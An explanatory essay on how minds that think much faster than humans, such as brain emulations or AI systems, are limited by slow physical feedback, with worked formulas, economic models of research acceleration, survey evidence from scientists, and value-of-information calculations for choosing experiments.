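# Planning and acting when thought is cheap and physical feedback is slow

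## What it means to think faster than the world responds

An agent thinks faster than the world responds when it can work out its next step long before the result of its last one arrives. Humans sometimes experience this on a small scale, as when a chemist plans the next reaction over lunch and then waits overnight for the current one to finish. A mind that ran on a computer might always be in this situation, because chips could carry out its reasoning many times faster than a brain can, while cells would still divide, vans would still drive and people would still answer their mail at the usual pace. Such a mind would have far more capacity for thought than new evidence to think about, and would have to decide how to use the extra capacity.

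The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known name, speed superintelligence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry says such a system can do "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, software that copies the workings of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reprints a passage in which Bostrom supposes that an emulation at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

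In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a whole society built on the same technology. He calls the emulations "ems" and sorts them by speed. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, which he expects to be typical. Neither writer's argument requires the fast mind to be wiser than a human, so emulations are a convenient test case in which only speed changes. The same arithmetic applies to any machine that does human-level thinking quickly.

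### Two clocks

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it. The speed ratio, written *s*, is the number of seconds of human-equivalent thought that a mind completes in one second of wall-clock time. Subjective time measures how much thinking the mind gets done:

subjective time = *s* × wall-clock time

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the same product, wall-clock time multiplied by speed of computation, to measure the duration of a conscious experience. For planning, only the amount of reasoning matters. A system that does a year's worth of reasoning while a parcel is in transit has all of that reasoning to allocate, whether or not it feels the year go by.

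| Wall-clock time | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day (a parcel delivery) | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week (a cell culture) | 19 years | 19,000 years |

A subjective year takes a little under nine hours of wall-clock time at *s* = 1,000 and about 31.5 seconds at *s* = 1,000,000.

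Writers on the subject often use a falling cup as an example. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes one from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an emulation running at a thousand times human speed finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a coffee mug falls to the floor. In Bostrom's later version, the emulation runs at ten thousand times human speed and a teacup seems to take "several hours" to fall. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which comes to an hour and a quarter at that speed, so "several hours" is somewhat too long.

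### The loop

Most purposeful work repeats a cycle. The agent thinks about what to do, acts, waits for the result and learns from it. The feedback delay is the wall-clock time between the action and the information it returns. If a human would need time *T* for the thinking and *L* for the learning, and if the action takes *A* and the feedback delay is *W*, one cycle takes

(*T* + *L*) / *s* + *A* + *W*

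As *s* grows, only thinking, learning and actions inside a computer, such as a program editing a file, take less time. An action that needs a robot arm still takes as long as the arm does.

Suppose a biologist needs a day of thought per experiment, an hour at the bench and a week for the cells to grow, so each cycle lasts eight days and an hour. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster (*s* = 1,000) finishes the day of thought in 86 seconds, but the cycle still lasts a little over seven days. The fast mind therefore experiences 7,000 subjective days of waiting for each day of thinking, compared with the biologist's seven.

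Learning speeds up in a limited sense. A fast mind can read a result, compare it with every earlier result and revise its theories in moments, but the experiment still returns only one result. If a week-long culture shows only whether a drug killed the cells, the mind gets that one fact per week at any value of *s*, and thinking harder about it cannot reveal what next week's culture would show. An agent can often get more computing power, but it cannot recover a week that has passed. Sandberg (2019), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and ethics of compressing time, credits Örjan Ekeberg with the point that time is a non-renewable resource.

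Planning therefore depends on the product of the speed ratio *s* and the feedback delay, rather than on either alone. A kilo-em that waits one second and a human who waits 17 minutes can do the same amount of thinking between observations, and they have the same reason to do it. Even a mind with an enormous speed ratio would hardly have a waiting problem if every action returned its result within a microsecond.

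### Speed, copies and cost

A mind might run at a thousand times human speed, run as a thousand human-speed copies, or need almost no resources to think. These are different advantages, but discussions of digital minds often conflate them because computers might make all three possible.

Serial speed, measured by *s*, is how quickly one thought can follow another. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) describes a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain, which might get two seconds' worth of thinking for each second of ours. Sotala notes that even a ten per cent advantage gives the faster mind more than an extra month of thinking time over a year.

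Copies add thinking without making any one chain of thought longer. During a one-day delivery, a thousand human-speed copies and a single kilo-em each complete a thousand days of reasoning. The copies do as well as the kilo-em at assessing a thousand candidate molecules one by one, but not at a proof in which each step depends on the one before, because each copy has had only a day to think. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, adds that copies must also spend effort on communicating, and suggests that a single mind of comparable speed can do anything a group can at least as well. It considers the counterexample that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast mind could vary its approach over time. This reply works better for approaches than for knowledge, which the single mind would first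 have to acquire.

More hardware does not automatically bring more speed. Sotala applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a computation can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If *f* is 95 per cent, a thousand processors give a speedup of about 20. Sotala thinks the spare capacity might go into something like a larger working memory, which would let the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in a decision.

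Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. A kilo-em would then cost a thousand times as much per hour as a human-speed em but the same per thought, so speed alone doesn't make thinking cheaper. At the slow end, each thought costs more. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a mind at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory, so below some speed memory accounts for most of the cost and slowing down saves little.

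A kilo-em that thinks throughout a one-day delivery uses 2.7 years of human-speed computing. If the better plan that results is worth less than that computing, the em should pause or slow down. Hanson's ems can change speed by changing hardware. The prediction that a fast mind will deliberate at length while it waits therefore assumes that thought is cheap as well as fast. Thought is cheap here when deliberation takes little time and few resources compared with acting and waiting for the result. A slow program that costs a few pence a day to run may meet that condition when its next action is a million-pound drilling operation.

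### Where the delay comes from

Some delays come from physical processes, such as cells dividing, concrete setting and metals corroding, whose rates depend on chemistry and temperature. Machinery is slow too, but a fast mind has some choice of machinery. Small limbs can move back and forth more quickly than large ones, and Hanson calculates that the natural body for a kilo-em would be about a millimetre tall. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might also cope with a slow world by being very tiny or by being virtual. Actions in a virtual setting run at machine speed, which is one reason to expect fast minds to prefer digital work, though being tiny or virtual wouldn't make a cell culture grow faster.

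Transport and signalling delays grow with distance. At *s* = 1,000, a van's one-hour trip across a city takes 42 subjective days, and Hanson expects that such slow deliveries would push ems strongly towards local production. Messages can travel no faster than light. Hanson puts the greatest distance at which kilo-ems can talk comfortably in virtual reality at 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which is a tenth of a second to a kilo-em, roughly a human reaction time. For minds a thousand times faster still, the distance falls to 15 metres, so two of them on opposite sides of a large building would notice a lag.

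The remaining delays come from waiting for other minds. If a person takes a minute to answer a question, a kilo-em waits 17 hours of its own time. These delays differ from the others because the other party's speed can vary. Two ems can agree on a speed, although a human cannot join them. Hanson expects em speeds to clump, with each common speed about eight times the one below.

Institutions are slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop. An employee can stop a shoplifter at once, but the firm can act that quickly only because it set its procedures months or years earlier. Anything that needs new thought from the firm as a whole takes far longer.

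### How large the ratio could be

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that digital minds might eventually run about ten million times faster than humans, because transistors fire about that much faster than brain cells, and that people would look to them like plants or rocks. He illustrates this with a slow-motion video from *Stainless*, a series by the artist Adam Magyar, in which a train glides into a station past commuters who hardly move. Critch describes the footage as slowed about a hundredfold, but PRI (2015) reports that Magyar filmed at 1,300 frames per second, which is about 54 times slower than life when played at the standard 24. The illustration still works despite the error. To a digital mind at *s* = 1,000, the platform would move some 18 times more slowly than in the film. At ten million, it would move about 185,000 times more slowly, and one second on the platform would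 last 116 days.

The figure of ten million is more doubtful because it is a ratio between components. In an excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, which peak at about 200 firings per second, with a modern processor, which runs at about two billion cycles per second. He uses this to argue that brains are bad at long sequences of operations, a more modest claim than that a whole mind would speed up by the same factor.

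*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 essay, makes the objection in detail. A tick of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, lasts about a nanosecond, but no useful thinking fits into one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, took about 4.5 microseconds, and one that used the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. A large language model might need 200 of these efficient multiplications in a row to produce one token, a word or fragment of a word. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second in sequence. The chip could serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but this parallel capacity does not change *s*.

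The author then denies that the machine learning models of the day thought faster than humans in any meaningful sense. This goes too far, because it rests on an estimate that the brain has enough raw computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and capacity is not serial speed. In the discussion below the essay, the author estimates that a language model writes perhaps 20 words per second, compared with one word per second for a quick human typist. By that measure *s* was about 20, although people presumably think faster than they type.

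Special hardware might run AI much faster. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a network with a separate circuit for every connection could run around a million times faster than a brain. The engineer calculated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The essay's author answered that signals take time to cross that much silicon, and that later layers of a network have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer proposed linking many separate chips optically, but thought nobody would build the machine soon because slower, shared systems earn more from the same silicon. I think the exchange leaves the physics unsettled but supports the sceptical view of how fast anyone is likely to run these models.

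A more careful version of the component argument gives a smaller number. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neural spike. A digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a point about what physics permits on existing transistors, and they leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that step needed much more than a thousand sequential operations, but they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure.

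The competing numbers fit one rough formula. If transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a machine needs *k* transistor steps in sequence for each neural step it replaces, then

*s* ≈ 10,000,000 / *k*

Critch's figure is based on a *k* of 1, and the supplement's figure is based on a *k* of 1,000. The ratio of 20 for 2024 language models corresponds to a *k* of about 500,000. The disagreement is over how far engineers can reduce *k* and what that would require.

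The ratio also depends on the task and on the quality of work that counts as human-equivalent. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to think than the best human players to match their play, so the programs' *s* for top-level chess was far below 1. A single value of *s* for a whole mind is therefore a simplification, and 1,000 and 1,000,000 are illustrative values rather than forecasts. The planning problem also arises at lower values. At *s* = 20, a one-week cell culture lasts 140 subjective days.

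## How much waiting limits a fast mind

A fast mind finishes its thinking sooner, but it can't finish a project until the last result comes in. Suppose that a person doing the project would spend a share *w* of the wall-clock time waiting and the rest thinking, and that the two don't overlap. A mind with speed ratio *s* does the thinking *s* times faster and waits just as long, so it completes the project faster by a factor of

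1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

This is Amdahl's law, with waiting in place of the sequential part of a computation. As *s* grows, the thinking term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*w*. If half of a project is waiting, the project still takes half the original time even with an infinitely fast mind.

For the biologist with the week-long cell cultures, waiting and bench work take up 88 per cent of each cycle, so a replacement that thought infinitely fast would complete each cycle only 1.14 times as fast.

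| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up at *s* = 10 | At *s* = 50 | At *s* = 1,000 | Limit (1/*w*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

Where waiting takes up most of the time, a speed ratio of *s* = 10 gives nearly all of the possible gain. A very high ratio is worthwhile only in work that already involves little waiting.

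The true limit may be lower still, because people also think while they wait. If a chemist can finish planning the next reaction while the current one runs, planning it faster saves no time.

### Thought that shortens the wait

The bound applies to a fast mind that follows the same plan as a human. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, with 40 days of thinking and ten six-day trials run one after another. At *s* = 50, the thinking takes 19 hours and the project takes 60.8 days, so the mind finishes about 1.6 times as fast as the person. If the mind studies each result more closely and needs only four trials, the waiting falls to 24 days, the project takes 24.8 days, and the speed-up is about 4. This exceeds the earlier limit of 1.67, which assumed ten trials.

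The extra study takes time too. Running six fewer trials saves 36 days, but a person who needed 36 more days of thought to do without them would gain nothing. In those 36 days, a mind at *s* = 50 could think for 1,800 subjective days, or almost five years, and a mind at *s* = 1,000 could think for nearly a century.

So the value of a high speed ratio depends mostly on whether extra thought can reduce the waiting. A mind might choose more informative experiments, replace some of them with simulation, run several at once or start the next step before a result arrives. If none of the ten trials depended on another, running them all at once would leave a single six-day wait. Each of these methods shortens the total wait, which raises the maximum speedup that faster thinking can provide.

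### Jones's model of research

Economists have a more general version of the bound, in which the scarce resource is money. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large collection of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, a category that covers microscopes as well as AI, can do some. Three quantities then determine the rate of progress:

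- γ, the share of tasks that machines can do;
- *M*, the average productivity of machines at those tasks;
- θ, the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how far the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

The value of θ sets how the model averages the output of different tasks. With θ = 1, it takes an ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. With θ = −1, it takes the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean to combine the speeds of a computer's parts. As θ falls further, the result approaches the output of the worst task.

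A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among tasks to make the fastest progress it can. Jones proves that the short-run return to a small improvement in machines then equals machines' share of spending. If that share is a third, machines that are 1 per cent more productive raise the rate of progress by a third of 1 per cent. US and OECD figures imply a share of roughly a third, because about two-thirds of research spending goes on labour. This may still overstate AI's effect, since much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials.

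Larger improvements bring less than this rule suggests, because machines' share of spending falls as they get better. If *m* is the share at the start and θ = −1, infinitely productive machines multiply the rate of progress by

1 / (1 − *m*)²

If *m* is one third, that gives 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the microscopes and particle accelerators stay as they are, the figure falls to 1.44. Weaker bottlenecks raise the figure, but not enormously. With θ = −1/2, the 2.25 becomes about 3.4.

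Suppose instead that machines do half of all tasks and initially produce the same output per dollar as people, so they take half the budget. Making them infinitely productive then gives at most a fourfold gain. Amdahl's law would give only a twofold gain because it doesn't account for moving the budget. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend their half of the money on the human tasks, which doubles the output of those tasks as well. Money can hire more researchers or buy more incubators, but it can't make cells divide sooner, so the limit is twofold when the remaining tasks are waits of that kind.

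Progress speeds up far more when machines take over tasks from people. In Jones's main example, infinitely productive machines that take over a quarter of the research tasks people do now could speed up progress by at most 4 times. The limit rises to 10 times if they take over about half of those tasks, and to 225 times if they take over 90 per cent. Jones therefore expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

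These numbers depend heavily on θ. Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found values below zero in all of them, with a median near −1. That study looked at variation in the people on research teams rather than in their machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can invert the matrix for one large regression in a minute, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that pace. This example is good evidence about tools that do one task very well. It is weaker evidence about a mind that could do most of the thinking in a project, which is the case where Jones's formula allows very large gains.

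### "Thinkism" and the marginal returns to intelligence

Technology writer Kevin Kelly's essay *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, argues informally that waiting limits a fast mind. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to several peptide laboratories and receives the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

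Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and the experiments that would produce them take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly also anticipates the reply that a fast mind could simulate the cell. He says the simulation might run at any speed, but someone would have to test it against real cells, and those tests could go no faster than the cells do.

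In the Technium essay, Kelly grants that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, perhaps significantly. He is arguing against instant discovery, so he only needs to show that *w* is above zero. He doesn't estimate how large *w* is, or how many experiments a cure for cancer would take if someone chose them better. One detail of the scenario he mocked has come closer to reality than he expected. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes far better than earlier methods did, although it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining.

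Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from many of the same obstacles but reaches a much more optimistic forecast. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking what more intelligence would add to a task, and what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

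He expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits. For example, it might develop a method that learns from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He predicts that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei bases this on how past discoveries were made. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the length of experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of these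 discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue many at once.

Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year. Running experiments and building new hardware take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

Under this bound, the forecast tenfold compression is possible only if waits add up to no more than a tenth of the present schedule. A field that now spends 60 per cent of its time waiting would have to cut its sequential waits at least sixfold, however fast the thinking became. The CRISPR story is some evidence that better thinking could do this, but hindsight makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria and had no easy way to tell which would become a tool.

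Jones applies his model to Amodei's AI. If θ = −1 and computers can't do more than half of current human research tasks, even millions of geniuses would not bring a tenfold acceleration. Amodei would probably answer that his AI could also direct robots and human assistants. That would automate more tasks, but a robot that takes over the pipetting still has to wait for the cells. A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum thread about the essay, instead thinks Amodei is too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable.

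### Slow companies and fast ones

AI experiments run on computers, so the scarce input is usually chips rather than cells or clinical trials. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much AI research would gain from faster thinking.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
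| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

All three companies have the same total computing and differ only in labour. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers run at *s* = 50, and so get 50 subjective years per calendar year.

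Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases labour by at least as large a factor as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would severely hold back a company, but that very fast ones would hardly help it, has to explain why the returns to speed run out right at human speed.

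Greenblatt and Lifland consider several such explanations:

- Extra workers get in one another's way. The comparison allows for this by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger.
- A week may be an unusually bad length of time for people to work in, because of the cost of getting started. Greenblatt accepts that the step from a week to a year probably matters more than the step from a year to 50 years.
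- A few excellent researchers may matter more than a high average. SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp mainly improves the rest.
- Companies may already have balanced their spending on staff and chips. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times more water barely increases the crop.

Greenblatt gives little weight to the wheat example. The computing available to AI researchers grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years to 2025 and remained useful, so he doubts that labour and computing are productive only within a narrow range of proportions. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. Taking their own speed as normal, they could make the same comparison and wrongly conclude that thinking at human speed would hardly help them.

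Readers of *Slow corporations* raised stronger objections on a forum. One argued that the scarce input is the number of experiments at close to the size of the best current models, rather than computing as such. Because models grew along with computing, that number may not have grown much, and the seven orders of magnitude would then be weak evidence. Researchers often find that an idea works in a small model but fails in a large one, and some ideas may show no measurable effect in a small model. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that it would then use about a thousandth of the training computation, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The critic found that strategy plausible.

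Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher. AI companies have built their methods around a very different ratio, and SlowCorp would struggle partly because those methods didn't suit it. If there had always been so few researchers per chip, people would have automated much more of the routine work long ago. AutomatedCorp has no advantage that corresponds to this part of SlowCorp's handicap, which makes the tenfold estimate less certain. A third reader worried that a thousand research groups might each find the same 20 insights, and thought that tenfold was more likely than twentyfold.

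The comparison also leaves out the wait for each result, which is the delay a fast mind would notice most. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore AutomatedCorp's apparent ability to run a training job for five years, because everything would really have to fit into one calendar year. At *s* = 50, a two-month training run lasts more than eight subjective years. Their argument is only about how much progress fast minds could make with a fixed amount of computing.

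### Can thought replace computing power?

Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of computing caps research effort no matter how much thought is added. In Jones's terms, σ = 1 / (1 − θ), so his θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

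Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected figures for staff, wages, computing and chip prices between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and people as chips got cheaper relative to wages.

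The first version of their analysis uses raw computing as the input and estimates σ at 2.58, which makes thought and computing good substitutes. The second version accounts for the growing size of the best models by using the number of near-full-size experiments a company can afford, and it estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ has no meaning in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive.

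The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make that version's estimate badly wrong.

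Estimates from other industries are a rough substitute for direct evidence. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If thought and computing started with equal weight, a σ of 0.7 would cap the gain from infinite thought at about fivefold, and a σ of 0.5 at twofold. Manufacturing is a weak guide to research, however, because a researcher can sometimes think of a way to do without an experiment, whereas a car worker usually can't do without the production line.

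AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* saw possible gains from designing experiments better, catching subtle bugs and analyzing results faster. They were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one. The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis also differ on this point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that models of research are probably misleading far outside the conditions that produced the data. No company between 2014 and 2024 had 50 times as much thought per chip as its rivals, so past spending is a poor guide to what such a company could do.

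### What scientists report so far

Today's AI tools bring a mild version of the same change, because they speed up some of the thinking in science but leave most physical experiments as slow as before. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, examines how this affects scientists. It draws on about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

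The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they used most of this time for more research. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

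Given the bound, we would expect a backlog. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number it generates from ten to fifteen, five more ideas go untested each month. The laboratory gets no extra results unless having more ideas to choose from lets it test better ones.

Checking AI output also uses up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The time needed varies by field. Hall gives the example of a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, and a predicted protein function, which they have to test in a living system through a slow experiment.

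The evidence has clear weaknesses. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and both the hours and the backlog are self-reported. Google also sells the kind of tool it was studying. Even if the seven-hour figure is accurate, it is less than a fifth of a 40-hour week, so the survey shows the effects of a small speed-up, not one close to *s* = 50. A separate study suggests a similar pattern in where AI helps. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

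Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the quality of the untested ideas, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so testing some of the backlog may teach little. A laboratory with room for ten experiments a month has to choose which to run. Codreanu hopes that AI can help rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but these criteria can conflict, since the easiest idea to test may matter least.

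## Choosing which experiment to run

Decision theorists would rank a backlog of experiments by the value of information, which is how much an agent can expect a decision to improve if it learns a given fact first. In the early 1960s, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to calculate this value before collecting any data (Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues, 2023, *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*). Ronald Howard developed the general theory in 1966, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) credits him with the principle that an observation is worth the improvement in the decision that follows it.

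For an experiment, the quantity to calculate is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = Eₓ[ maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *x*) ] − maxₐ E(*U* | *a*)

Here *x* is a possible result, *a* is an available action and *U* is the payoff. For each possible result, the agent finds the best action and its payoff. It averages these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result, then subtracts the payoff of the best action it could take now. The same calculation works for asking a person a question.

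### A worked example

Suppose a company can launch a product that will earn 100 if it is good and lose 80 if it is bad. The company estimates a 0.6 chance that it is good. Launching now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, and not launching has a value of 0. A test would give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the product is good or bad.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance that the product is then good | Expected value of launching | Best action |
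| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 58% | 93% | 87.6 | Launch |
| Negative | 42% | 14% | −54.3 | Don't launch |

With the test, the company launches only after a positive result, for an expected value of 0.58 × 87.6 = 50.8. The test is therefore worth 50.8 − 28 = 22.8, and the company should run it if the delay and any fees cost less than that. A perfect test would be worth 32, the expected loss from launching a bad product.

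A test that was right 65 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the company would launch whatever the test showed. Even after a negative result, launching would still have a slightly positive expected value.

The best test can also depend on how much each day of delay reduces a test's value. Suppose a quick test takes a day and is 80 per cent accurate, which makes it worth 13.6 before delay is counted, while the 90 per cent test takes a week and is worth 22.8. If each day of delay subtracts 1, the slow test is worth more, at 15.8 compared with 12.6. If each day subtracts 2, the quick test is worth more, at 11.6 compared with 8.8.

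According to a theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, it is always better to wait for an experiment's result if it might change the decision and neither the experiment nor the wait has a downside. Faster thinking doesn't remove the downside of waiting or change the 22.8 figure, but it makes such calculations quick enough to do for far more experiments.

### The cost of working it out

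The launch problem fits in a table because it has only two states, two actions and one test. Few real problems are that simple, but Fleischhacker and colleagues found a simple formula for the value of data when forecasting a whole number, such as weekly demand, if the penalty is the square of the error. If existing knowledge carries as much weight as α observations, *n* new observations provide *n* / (*n* + α) of the value of unlimited data. When α is 4, the first four observations provide half of that value and the next eight provide another quarter.

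Most problems have no such formula. Fleischhacker and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called the question of how large a sample should be "embarrassingly difficult to answer". A scientist who spent an hour estimating the value of each of 200 candidate experiments would need 25 eight-hour days, longer than many of the experiments would take. Scientists instead rely on rules of thumb, such as repeating what worked last time or testing their favourite hypothesis first.

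Such shortcuts can be rational. In work published from 1988 to 1991, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about whether further reasoning is worthwhile. They treated each computation as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

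Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the launch is worth 32, so the company should do at most 32 computations on average if each costs 1, or 32,000 if each costs 0.001. The useful number may be far lower, because thinking about an untested product can't reveal everything that a test would.

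The limit applies only to the average. Suppose an agent is choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second option to learn which. One simulated success and one simulated failure cancel out, returning the agent to its original beliefs, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. Hay and colleagues use this case to show that even an optimal agent will occasionally do more computation than the decision is worth.

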